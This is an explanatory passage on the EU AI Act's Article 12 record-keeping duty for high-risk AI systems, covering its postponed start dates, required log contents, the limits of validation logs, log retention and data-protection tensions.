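In the European Union, the main legal duty to keep such records comes from Article 12 of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. High-risk systems include remote biometric identification and safety components of some regulated products. A hotel-booking assistant is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

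The duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it in July, partly because technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. Systems on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

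The EU AI Act's *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and oversee its operation. It doesn't mention schemas, validators or rejected attempts. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's compliance guide, *Record-Keeping*, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

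Logs of validation decisions would probably cover part of the duty. A sudden rise in rejections may reveal a new risk, and version numbers help show when a system changed. But a log that records only "accepted" and "rejected" can't reveal a harmful output that passed, so it would be a weak basis for monitoring. The operator would also need the inputs, the outputs and any later corrections.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough when people and AI systems make decisions together, because many failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. For example, if a clerk approves every booking without reading it, the validator's log looks normal. The argument is reasonable as a view of what monitoring needs, but Article 12 doesn't explicitly require records of the human role for most systems. Standards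 may settle the question. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management.

A log could also comply with Article 12 without allowing a replay, since the article doesn't generally require operators to keep old reference data or validator code. According to the compliance guide, organisations that use high-risk systems must keep logs for at least six months, so the logs may be gone if a customer complains in the seventh. Keeping everything forever isn't a simple solution, because data protection law applies to personal data in the logs, such as a customer's email about a parent's wheelchair.
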